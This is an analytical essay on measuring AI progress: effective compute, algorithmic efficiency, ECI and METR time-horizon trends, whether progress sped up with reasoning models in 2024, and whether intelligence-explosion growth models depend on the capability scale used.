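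They then applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth stays close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. The model forecasts a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than under the simple trend. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the levelling-off is real, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

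Whitfill and colleagues' model treats effective compute as a single quantity, but its main conclusion would still hold with some scale dependence. In the example with *b*/*a* = 1.25, effective compute on the old baseline grows in proportion to *C*^1.25, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of effective compute. In the model, this happens because slower compute growth leads to fewer new algorithms, whereas with a scale-dependent algorithm, developers get less extra benefit from an algorithm they already have.

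A company that kept the size of its training runs fixed while expanding its experiments could help distinguish between these explanations. With *r* at about 0.95, the estimate that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI, their model predicts that the horizon would keep growing at about half its former rate. If all the gains came from scaling up old algorithms, the horizon would stop growing.

Forethought estimates from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months for someone with a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the slower progress came from one change, the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Forethought warns that the past may be a poor guide in either direction, because larger training runs could reveal useful algorithms that make little difference at today's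 scale.

The same estimates affect forecasts about regulation. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, and expects the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a run at the limit would be equivalent to a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the original algorithms. If many of the efficiency gains appear only in larger runs, the limit would remain effective for longer.

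The delays Whitfill and colleagues forecast could also be too long. Kwa and colleagues expect compute limits to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but they think companies will partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. Redwood Research expects a lag of perhaps two or three years between a slowdown in compute and a slowdown in AI progress, whereas Whitfill and colleagues assume no delay between obtaining compute and deploying better models.

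Becker, writing as joelbkr, has since become less worried about the compute slowdown. He notes that some algorithmic progress may not depend on compute and that AI labour could greatly increase the research effort. He now leans towards the view that AI will reach remarkable milestones before the slowdown matters. The recent pace of METR's trend supports this view, at least for the milestone of a one-month time horizon at 50% success. AI would reach that milestone by about mid-2027 if horizons kept doubling every four months.

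### Larsen's objections

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argues that people usually leave effective compute undefined, without saying which test defines equal performance, which techniques make up the baseline, or at what scale they measure the gain. His examples come from AI companies' safety policies. One Anthropic policy defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements to pre-training or fine-tuning, and gave prediction loss as one way to track it. It didn't specify the baseline techniques or the scale. An OpenAI policy called for new safety tests after a twofold increase in effective compute but, Larsen says, didn't define the term at all.

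The choice of test can make a large difference. Larsen points out that letting a model reason step by step improves its performance on tasks but not its prediction loss. Epoch AI, in an essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, compares GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o with less than 10% more training compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI estimates that spending the extra compute on pre-training instead would have barely changed the scores. A company that tracked only prediction loss could therefore miss a large increase in capability.

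Even actual training compute has unclear boundaries. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of BERT's training compute. That is a gain of more than 30 times if only DistilBERT's own training run is counted. But DistilBERT needed BERT as a teacher, and training both models took slightly more compute than training BERT alone. Developers also spend compute on writing synthetic training data and on training separate models that grade answers, and regulators have not always counted this compute.

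A more basic problem arises when no amount of compute would let the old algorithm match the new one. Gundlach and colleagues note that the gain may then be undefined. As the new model approaches the old algorithm's limit, the gain can become extremely large. Suppose the old algorithm's loss can never fall below 3.0, and its distance from that floor shrinks in proportion to *C*^(−0.1). The old algorithm would need 10¹⁰ times more compute to get from 3.1 to 3.01, so a new model that made this small improvement would count as that large a gain in effective compute. If the new model reached 2.99, the gain would be undefined. Larsen similarly imagines a millionfold gain from switching to transformers even though the real difference in capability is small.

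Such a model still has a measurable loss, so the problem comes from the choice of baseline. One can switch to a newer reference algorithm, but then the earlier figures also need converting, which is possible only if there is a range of scores that both algorithms can reach.

Larsen would rather use benchmark scores directly. A company could, for example, run its full set of safety tests after every 5% improvement on a simple benchmark. This rule is much clearer, but it brings back the problem that equal gains in score can reflect unequal gains in capability, and a model above 95% can't gain another five points. Larsen also accepts that companies could cheat by making a model do badly on the chosen benchmark, though they could lower its effective compute in the same way.

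When asked why policies shouldn't simply use actual FLOP, he replied that a big algorithmic improvement could give two models with the same FLOP very different capabilities. Epoch AI's essay still lists some advantages of actual compute. Developers roughly know the amount before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and it is comparable across companies. It can help regulators decide which models to examine, even though it doesn't show exactly what those models can do.

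### Short ranges and a stated baseline

The formula for the gain shows when a single multiplier is accurate enough. The next table gives the factor by which the gain changes as compute grows. The ratio of 1.045 comes from Gundlach and colleagues' exponents for the older and newer transformers, and the ratio of 1.39 comes from their exponents for the LSTM and the newer transformer.

| Increase in compute | *b*/*a* = 1.045 | *b*/*a* = 1.25 | *b*/*a* = 1.39 |
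|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.03 | 1.19 | 1.31 |
| 10 times | 1.11 | 1.78 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.9 | 32 | 220 |

A single multiplier can describe the difference between two similar transformers over a wide range of scales, and its error will probably be smaller than the other uncertainties. Even between an LSTM and a transformer, a multiplier measured at one scale is off by only about 30% at twice the compute, but that multiplier becomes useless over the millionfold ranges of compute that long histories and long forecasts cover.

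A claim about a fixed level of performance also remains valid regardless of what happens at other levels. Matching GPT-2's loss took 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019, and matching the image-recognition system AlexNet took 44 times less in 2019 than in 2012. Each figure has a clear test, target and starting date. But neither shows how much compute better algorithms will save on the largest model of 2028.

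Cunningham and colleagues use effective compute in this more careful way. Their model of AI that helps improve AI treats a doubling of algorithmic efficiency as equivalent to a doubling of training compute. This lets them estimate the effect of better algorithms using data on the effect of more compute, because those data are easier to find. They state that the substitution requires algorithmic progress to be equally fast at every scale, and they cite Gundlach and colleagues' evidence against this. They ask AI companies to publish efficiency estimates at several scales so that others can measure the two effects separately.

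## Whether progress sped up in 2024 on every measure

A big enough improvement in training methods should change how fast measured capability grows, as well as estimates of effective compute. The most likely example is the development of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports faster progress on three of four measures since about then.

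### Eight curves on four measures

The three measures that sped up are the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from several contests and benchmarks. The fourth is an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. To build the mathematics and WeirdML indices, Epoch AI fitted item response models to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks.

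Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line. Two allowed a sudden change. One of these used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the other was a line that could bend at one date. The other five steepened gradually, and the fastest of them was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

Curves with more adjustable parts usually fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the typical error over the next six months, a window chosen in advance. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, one of which prevented a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four.

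| Measure | Predictions start after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Log time horizon | January 2024 | Faster |
| ECI | June 2024 | Faster |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | Faster |
| WeirdML index | January 2025 | No change |

On the three measures where progress sped up, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

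Epoch AI cautions that the study can't give a precise growth rate, because on any one of the three measures, some other upward-bending curves also predicted well. It also notes that the measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. This suits both fields to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, and progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check. Finally, it adds that "reasoning" is a loose label, because within a few months developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer.

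### Gradual acceleration and sudden breaks

Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting any curve, so steady exponential growth in minutes counted as a constant pace.

A change of scale can remove any gradual acceleration. Suppose a score *y* follows one of Epoch AI's curves, *y* = *a* + *b* · e^(*ct*). Then ln(*y* − *a*) equals ln *b* + *ct*, which is a straight line. Each of the five gradual curves has an order-preserving transformation that straightens it, and the reverse transformation would turn a straight line into an accelerating curve.

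A sudden change of slope is different. Let *f*(*t*) be capability at time *t*, and let *g* be a smooth order-preserving transformation, meaning one that has no corners of its own and never goes flat. The chain rule gives:

slope on the new scale = *g*′(*f*(*t*)) · *f*′(*t*)

Capability is at the same level just before and just after the bend, so *g*′ has the same value at both points and cancels out of the ratio of the two slopes. The ratio therefore stays the same even though both slopes change.

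An example can use real slopes from an earlier analysis, in which Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 models that had set ECI records between December 2021 and December 2025. The lines fit best with the bend on 8 April 2024. The table assumes an ECI of 128 at the bend, converted to minutes with the formula from Ho and colleagues.

| Scale | Slope per year just before | Slope per year just after | Ratio |
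|---|---|---|---|
| ECI points | 8.34 | 15.46 | 1.85 |
| Natural logarithm of ECI | 0.065 | 0.121 | 1.85 |
| Minutes of time horizon | 7.7 | 14.3 | 1.85 |

Measured in minutes, the slope keeps rising before and after the bend, so the ratio of the two slopes is 1.85 only at the bend. Comparing whole years before and after it would give a different ratio.

The ratio also changes if capability jumps at the break, because *g*′ differs before and after the jump. Epoch AI's preferred description has such a jump. In its update with data up to 1 September 2026, the trend for non-reasoning models stood at 132.6 on the day o1-mini came out and was rising by 6.4 points a year. The trend for reasoning models started at 137.3 and rose by 14.2 points a year, 2.2 times as fast. By Ho and colleagues' formula, the 4.7-point jump also doubles the time horizon, so the slope in minutes just after the jump is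 about 4.6 times the slope just before it.

"Two to three times faster" is thus a statement about particular scales. The lead of the first reasoning models can be expressed in a way that no relabelling affects. On Epoch AI's classification, GPT-4.5 was the first non-reasoning model to score higher than o1-mini, and it came out five and a half months later. (The margins of error of the two scores overlap, so their order isn't certain.)

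The data don't clearly show the sudden break that would settle the matter. The two trends in the update are based on 23 record-setting models, and with so few points, a quick but gradual turn looks much like a sharp one. Some gradual curves also predicted well, so someone arguing that progress was steady could still choose a scale on which those curves are straight.

### A bend in April or a jump in September

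The date of the speed-up is hard to explain if reasoning models caused it. In Epoch AI's earlier analysis, the 90% interval for that date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before the first reasoning model came out.

This analysis dates the speed-up early partly because it required the two lines to meet. If capability jumped in September 2024, connected lines can reach the later scores only if the steeper one starts before the jump. The two separate trends in the update show the size of this effect. The line for reasoning models, when extended backwards, crosses the other line in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed.

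Progress also seems to have sped up among non-reasoning models alone. The next table uses the ECI values in the update to compare their progress before and after GPT-4o.

| Period | Gain in ECI | Length | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 2.6 | 14 months | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | 8.8 | 9.5 months | 11 |

The later rate isn't far below the 14 points a year of reasoning models. The earlier rate is uncertain because the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130. If GPT-4's true score is 121, the earlier rate was about 7 points a year, and progress still sped up. Reasoning can't be the whole cause, since none of these models is a reasoning model. Other changes in training, or a change in the tests, could have raised the scores of both kinds of model.

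The statistical evidence for the bend is fairly good but not overwhelming. Epoch AI resampled the record-setting models 2,000 times and compared a bent line with a straight one using AIC and BIC, two scores that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better in 90% of the samples on AIC and in about 80% on BIC. The interval for the ratio of the slopes is 1.3 to 3.1. The analysis did not compare the bend with a smooth exponential, and Epoch AI warns that ECI estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

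Searches of this kind can find a speed-up where none happened. Ho and colleagues' method also found a bend in April 2024, with a 1.95-fold increase in pace, just short of their twofold threshold. But on artificial data in which progress never sped up, the method wrongly detected a speed-up 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Epoch AI's later study partly addresses this concern, because a break that exists only by chance shouldn't help to predict new models.

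### How the tests changed

Smoothly rescaling a measure cannot create a sudden break in its trend. But the ECI and the time horizon both combine different kinds of tests, and the scale itself may change abruptly where one kind takes over from another. Steady progress would then appear to speed up or slow down suddenly at that point.

In the ECI's case, many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly on mathematics, coding or multi-step reasoning. In the fitted index, these discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. Without the fit's penalty on extreme values, the factor is about 2.

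Sharper benchmarks don't distort the trend if the fit estimates their sharpness correctly. But suppose the new benchmarks are twice as sharp as the old ones, and the fit estimates that they are only 1.5 times as sharp. A model that gains one unit of capability then raises its log-odds by 2 on the new benchmarks, and the fit converts this into 2/1.5 = 1.33 units. Steady progress would appear to speed up by a third. Correcting an error of this size would still leave a speed-up of about 1.4, down from Epoch AI's 1.85.

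The mix of skills could account for more. If models improved at steady rates of 12 points a year in reasoning and 4 in everything else, an index that weighted the two equally would rise by 8 points a year. If new benchmarks shifted the weights to 90% reasoning and 10% everything else, the index would rise by 11.2 points a year, which is 40% faster, although no skill had sped up. Starting from equal weights, even a complete switch to reasoning can't more than double the pace unless the other skills are getting worse. Such a shift could explain the whole factor of 1.85 only if the other skills had barely improved.

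The weights matter for current models too. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee, Epoch AI) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 overall, 170 on mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering. At 14 points a year, the six-point gap between the two fields equals about five months of progress.

The join between sets of tasks is easier to see in METR's suite. Its easiest tasks are the software atomic actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks from HCAST. A plot of the share of tasks that models solve bends upwards at about 25%, roughly where the atomic actions end.

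Longer tasks should distinguish more sharply between models because they chain many steps together. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a one-step task rises by five percentage points. On a task with 20 steps, it rises from 12% (0.9²⁰) to 36% (0.95²⁰). Steady improvement on single steps would therefore make the score rise faster once it depended mainly on longer tasks.

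METR's formula gives each model only one steepness for both short and longer tasks, so the fitted slope falls between the slopes that would suit each group. This would explain why the curve predicts too much success on short tasks. It would also explain the odd result for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell when METR changed its failures on short tasks into successes. Without those failures, the curve could better fit the sharper drop on longer tasks, and it reached 50% at a shorter task length.

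The timing fits this explanation less well. On METR's original suite, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 already had a time horizon of about five minutes, well beyond the 30 seconds of the longest atomic action. Epoch AI dates the 40% speed-up in time horizons to October 2024. Models didn't master every short task at once, so the join could have influenced the trend for some time after GPT-4, but it probably doesn't explain by itself a speed-up more than a year and a half later.

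The changes in the tests also make the agreement between two measures weaker evidence of a speed-up. Ho and colleagues point out that their 1.95-fold speed-up resembles the 1.75-fold one that Kwa and colleagues had tentatively noticed, in which the doubling time of horizons fell from seven months to four. But the two measures are not independent. Both use a logistic curve, cover largely the same models, and moved towards longer or more demanding reasoning tasks as models improved. Their agreement could therefore come from a shared distortion as well as from a real speed-up.

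### WeirdML and the analyses that could decide

At first glance, WeirdML seems like the ideal control because it is a single benchmark, so its scores don't depend on joining old tests to new ones. It shows no speed-up, which is what we would expect if changes in the tests caused the apparent speed-up on other measures.

Epoch AI's explanation predicts the same result. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on that setting, so progress could have sped up elsewhere but not there. The WeirdML result is therefore consistent with both explanations. A third possibility is that Epoch AI missed a real change, since the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and every prediction in the test came after them.

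The mathematics index doesn't separate them either. Among its main benchmarks, only MATH Level 5 dates from before 2024, and its discrimination is 30% to 40% lower than that of the later ones. Fitting each question separately reduces the risk of misjudging how well the new questions discriminate, but the mix of skills still changes.

A better analysis would hold the test constant while the models change:

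- For the ECI, researchers could refit the index on a fixed set of benchmarks with similar discriminations and the same mix of skills before and after 2024.
- For time horizons, they could drop the atomic actions, or give short and long tasks separate steepnesses, and look for the break again.
- For WeirdML, they could test more models from 2022 and 2023 to lengthen the early record, and then repeat the benchmark with tools and more attempts.

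If the break stayed at the same date and kept most of its size in the first two analyses, the models really did improve faster. If it mostly disappeared, it came from the tests. A speed-up that appeared on WeirdML only with tools and extra attempts would support Epoch AI's account. The first analysis is the hardest to do, because few benchmarks are both easy enough for GPT-4 to score well above zero and hard enough to separate the models of 2025. Epoch AI names this shortage as the main limitation of its study.

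Weaker models offer another check on whether the speed-up came from a switch in benchmarks or a change in training. A switch in benchmarks should make every group of models appear to improve faster on reaching the capability level where the new benchmarks begin, whatever the year, while a change in training should affect the models that adopt it at the time of the change, whatever their level. The 2024 speed-up of non-reasoning models fits both explanations, because these models reached the new benchmarks at about the time that training methods were changing. Models that reached the same level a year later without the new methods would be more informative.

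### The pace since 2024

The record ECI score has kept rising at the faster pace but has not clearly exceeded it. It rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 (August 2025) and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). In Epoch AI's data of 1 September, Fable 5's 162.5 was still the record, although the trend line had passed 165 by then. Astra's score of 166 is close to the trend line's value of 165.3 for 3 September and well inside the 90% prediction interval of 162 to 171. The next refit of the index moved GPT-5.6 Sol from 161 to 162, so a one-point difference from the trend means little.

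Time horizons are less useful for measuring the recent pace. In January 2026 METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by February METR (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated. The March 2026 correction cut recent horizons by up to 20% but has little effect on the slope. Horizons on the original suite doubled almost four times from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Cutting the final horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, or 8% of the total, which is too little to cancel a 40% speed-up.

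Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, which created another point where results from old and new tests are joined. A bend in the trend in late 2026 would therefore need the same checks as the one in 2024.

Whether there was a second speed-up may depend on which models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that a METR investigation at Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate uses the ECI and includes models that Anthropic has not released. thezvi accepts that the public models alone could support a different reading, in which capabilities jumped once at Claude Mythos and then advanced at the old pace. Outsiders can't check the scores of unreleased models, and Epoch AI's public data shows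 no such change.

AI may be improving more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these charts with data on how OpenAI staff use AI for research. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks that favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. This is consistent with Epoch AI's warning that the speed-up it found comes from fields where answers are easy to check. Naam's comparison covers only a few months of 2026, so it can't show whether progress on messy work also sped up in 2024.

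## Whether runaway growth depends on the measure

If AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, progress could keep speeding up without extra people or computers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that preliminary evidence supports this possibility. In some models of the process, AI capability becomes infinite by a finite date. Researchers generally treat such a date as the point by which the model must have stopped matching reality, not as a prediction. Changing the scale used to measure capability can turn exponential progress into steady progress, so it might also turn an explosion into less extreme growth.

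### The exponent in the feedback model

The simplest model of the feedback is:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*^*r*

*A* is the AI's ability or efficiency, *k* sets the overall speed, and *r* is the strength of the feedback. The relative growth rate, *k* · *A*^(*r* − 1), falls as *A* grows if *r* is below 1, stays constant if *r* is 1, and rises if *r* is above 1. In the last case growth is singular, meaning *A* exceeds every finite level before some finite date. The table starts from *A* = 1, with *k* = 1 and time in years.

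| Time | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

Economists usually reach this equation from a model of research:

d*A*/d*t* = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(1 − β)

Here *L* is research labour, δ is a constant, λ measures how strongly extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling its efficiency *A* doubles the labour it supplies, so *L* is proportional to *A* and the exponent *r* becomes 1 + λ − β.

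Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from Chan and colleagues. These values give an exponent of 1.39. If efficiency initially grows at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months, it reaches infinity in the equation after about 17 months. Li and colleagues use these values as an illustration and say their results are not forecasts.

Suppose that another researcher measures the same AI systems by *B* = *A*^*p*, where *p* is positive. The chain rule gives:

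d*B*/d*t* = *p* · *A*^(*p* − 1) · *k* · *A*^*r* = *p* · *k* · *B*^(1 + (*r* − 1)/*p*)

Measuring progress by *B* = *A*^*p* instead of *A* changes the exponent from *r* to 1 + (*r* − 1)/*p*. An exponent of 2 becomes 1.5 if *B* is the square of *A*, and 3 if *B* is the square root. The size of the exponent is therefore meaningful only for a given scale. But changing the scale doesn't move the exponent from one side of 1 to the other, or change the date of any singularity.

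Logarithms do more damage. With *B* = log *A*, the equation becomes:

d*B*/d*t* = *k* · e^((*r* − 1)*B*)

When *r* is 1, the right-hand side is *k*, so *A* grows exponentially while *B* grows linearly. The measure e^*A* would then grow as an exponential of an exponential. Whether growth is faster than exponential therefore depends on the scale as well as on AI. Even if time horizons began to grow faster than exponentially, the ECI could still rise more slowly than an exponential, because it is roughly linear in the logarithm of the horizon.

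Even growth that is heading for a singularity can look unremarkable on a logarithmic scale for a while. If the exponent is 1.39 and the scale starts at log *A* = 0, the percentage growth rate of log *A* falls until *A* has increased about 13-fold, and then rises.

### Growth without bound on both scales

Ord shows that singular growth is much less sensitive to the choice of scale. Let d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), where *f* can be any positive function. A small gain d*A* then takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), and adding up these times gives the date at which *A* becomes infinite:

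*t** = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), from the starting level to infinity

Growth is singular if the total time AI takes to climb through all the levels is finite. Relabelling the levels doesn't change how long each step takes, so the total is the same on every scale. Growth is therefore also singular in a new measure if that measure grows without bound over that climb. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. *A*, its square and its logarithm are all similar, so if growth is singular in one, it is singular in the others on the same date.

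This result is stronger than the one for powers of *A*, and it distinguishes faster-than-exponential growth that stays finite from growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. In the simple model, all faster-than-exponential growth is of the second kind. But if *f*(*A*) = *A* · log *A*, *A* grows doubly exponentially and is finite at every date. Its logarithm grows exponentially, and the logarithm of that logarithm grows linearly.

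Ord also gives a reason to expect growth of this kind instead of a singularity. Each round of feedback takes time, because someone or something has to design, train and deploy the next system. If a round can never take less than a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and twelve finite gains add up to a finite total. A singularity requires the length of a round to shrink towards zero fast enough. Rounds are measured in calendar time, so changing the capability scale can't remove this limit.

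Li and colleagues likewise find that any fixed delay prevents a singularity in their models with delayed feedback. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. With a three-month delay and the values of λ and β above, log *A* would eventually grow about 3.7-fold a year, which is explosive in *A* but only exponential in log *A*. Singular growth is the category that does not depend on the scale, but delays make it unlikely. The growth that remains possible can be exponential or faster, depending on the scale.

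### Infinite on one scale, 100% on another

Ord's result doesn't cover measures that have a ceiling. His example is the mean time between failures, which he also compares to METR's time horizon. Suppose the mean time between failures is 1/(1 − *t*) hours, with *t* in years, and mistakes occur at random at a constant rate within each task. The next table compares this mean time with the chance of finishing a one-hour task without a mistake.

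| Year | Mean time between failures | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 hours | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 hours | 90% |
| 0.99 | 100 hours | 99% |
| 1 | infinite | 100% |

Both columns describe the same system. The measure in the middle column becomes infinite after a year, while the chance of success climbs fairly steadily to 100% and can stay there. Real systems seldom reach perfect reliability, but reaching it would not be paradoxical.

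A "coordinate singularity" is an infinity that comes from the choice of coordinates. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained one at the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that changing coordinates removes it. The singularity at the centre remains in any coordinates.

METR's time horizon could likewise become infinite without any AI becoming infinitely capable. An infinite horizon would mean that a system never fails at the kinds of task in METR's suite, however long they are. Ord points out that such a system might still be unable to keep learning on the job, learn from a few examples or think creatively. Another system might solve harder problems with much less computing power. He therefore considers the time horizon a poor way to detect an intelligence explosion.

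Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, converts the horizon into a measure with an upper limit, the share of research work that AI automates. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon, and uses the time humans take on 96 METR tasks to estimate how the remaining work is spread over longer tasks. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If people do half of the work today, they do 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and about 3% after three. An infinite horizon corresponds to an automated share of 100%.

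Progress near the ceiling can still be important. In Tadepalli's model, raising automation by one percentage point, from 98% to 99%, halves the unautomated work that delays research. Relabelling the measure can't settle whether an infinity is harmless, because that depends on what the measured quantity does in the world.

### A threshold of 15% per ECI point

Cunningham and colleagues ask a more practical question, which is whether AI progress could accelerate while the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. They call this a "self-sustaining acceleration", and define it as a growth rate of algorithmic efficiency that rises as efficiency itself rises. In the simple feedback model, this means an exponent above 1. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

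return to research × research effort gained per ECI point × ECI points gained per unit of log efficiency > 1

- **Return to research:** the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, so the ratio is 1.
- **Research effort per ECI point:** the proportional increase in effective research from a model that scores one point higher. They have almost no direct evidence on this and leave it as the unknown.
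- **ECI points per unit of log efficiency:** about 6.5. This is the slope between ECI and the natural logarithm of training compute, which means about 15 points for a tenfold increase. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

The product exceeds 1 if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

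To compare this with experience, Cunningham and colleagues note that Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, below the threshold. At 15% a point, the same 16 points would have raised productivity more than ninefold.

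The 9% figure is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their speed-up, and faster engineering raises total research output by less because research also needs compute. But the return may have risen over the 16 points that the figure averages. The two Anthropic surveys that the AI Futures Project used put the speed-up at 1.25 times and then, seven months later, at 4 times. If the ECI rose at its usual 14 points a year in between, the speed-up grew by about 15% a point, which is right at the threshold. The two surveys are hard to compare, so this estimate mainly shows that the present evidence could easily fall on either side of the threshold.

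### Why the capability scale cancels

This calculation uses the ECI, whose spacing is open to dispute, yet the choice of capability measure makes no difference to the condition. By the chain rule, if *R* is research effort, *A* is efficiency and *C* is any measure of capability:

d ln *R* / d ln *A* = (d ln *R* / d*C*) · (d*C* / d ln *A*)

Capability doesn't appear on the left-hand side. If the capability scale is stretched, each unit of efficiency yields more points and each point yields less research, so the two changes cancel. The next table repeats the calculation with doublings of the time horizon, using Ho and colleagues' conversion of 4.7 ECI points per doubling.

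| Capability measure | Units gained per unit of log efficiency | Log research effort gained per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI points | 6.5 | 0.087 | 0.56 |
| Doublings of time horizon | 1.38 | 0.407 | 0.56 |

The loop is a little over half as strong as runaway growth requires on either measure. A researcher who multiplied the slope of 6.5 from the first row by the gain of 0.407 from the second would get 2.6 and wrongly conclude that runaway progress had begun.

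Both links must also be measured over the same part of the scale, which is harder to ensure. Cunningham and colleagues say that data on training compute are scarce for models since 2024, so the slope of 6.5 comes largely from older models. The estimated gain in research comes from models released since February 2025. If an ECI point meant something different for the newer models, the two errors would no longer cancel. For example, if each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute now added 13 points instead of 6.5, the threshold would be below 8%, and the estimate of 9% would exceed it. Avoiding this problem requires measuring both slopes on the same recent models.

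### Why the efficiency measure does not

The loop starts and ends with efficiency, so the claim that progress accelerates is a claim about how *A* grows. Replacing *A* with its square doesn't change whether progress accelerates, because efficiency then grows twice as fast in percentage terms but each unit of its logarithm adds half as many ECI points. Replacing *A* with its logarithm can change the conclusion, as it did in the feedback model.

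A larger difficulty is that estimates based on different tests of equal performance measure different quantities, rather than the same quantity on different scales. If the slope is still 6.5 and research inputs still triple every year, the published rates of algorithmic progress imply very different thresholds.

| Test of equal performance | Efficiency gain per year | Research gain needed per ECI point |
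|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1 times | 23% |
| Prediction loss (value used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 3 times | 15% |
| Time horizon | 3.5 times | 13% |
| General capability (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10 times | 7% |

Only the last row puts the threshold below 9%. A measure based on general capability also matches the slope best. Better algorithms and more compute have the same effect on ECI by definition if efficiency means the compute saved at equal ECI. If efficiency instead means the compute saved at equal prediction loss, treating their effects on ECI as the same requires an extra assumption, which fails if the gains from algorithms depend on scale.

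The ECI's own trend, a rise of about 14 points a year, provides a check on these rates. If training compute still grows fourfold a year, it accounts for about 9 of those points, which leaves 5 for algorithms and implies a threshold of about 22%. If training compute has hardly grown recently, algorithms account for nearly all 14 points and the threshold is about 8%. The comparison with 9% therefore depends on how much compute companies have used, which they mostly don't disclose.

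Tadepalli avoids part of the problem by working only with ratios of growth rates. He observes that the general level of AI technology "has no natural units", so data can't determine exponents such as β separately, though they can determine the ratio of efficiency's growth rate to that of research inputs. In his model, this ratio must exceed 1 for an explosion.

For the ratio, Tadepalli's model needs the efficiency of running AI researchers, not of training them, because running efficiency determines how many researchers a fixed stock of computers can support. Doubling the measure must therefore double the research labour from the same computers. Squaring the measure would double the ratio and make an explosion look far more likely without adding any labour.

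Tadepalli's main estimate of this efficiency comes from the falling compute needed to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond. On this measure, the natural log of efficiency rises by 1.17 a year and that of research staff by 0.86, a ratio of 1.36. Pooling this estimate with three from training lowers efficiency growth to 0.92 a year and the ratio to 1.07. The pooled ratio's 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so he can't tell whether the condition holds.

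### Efficiency explosions and intelligence explosions

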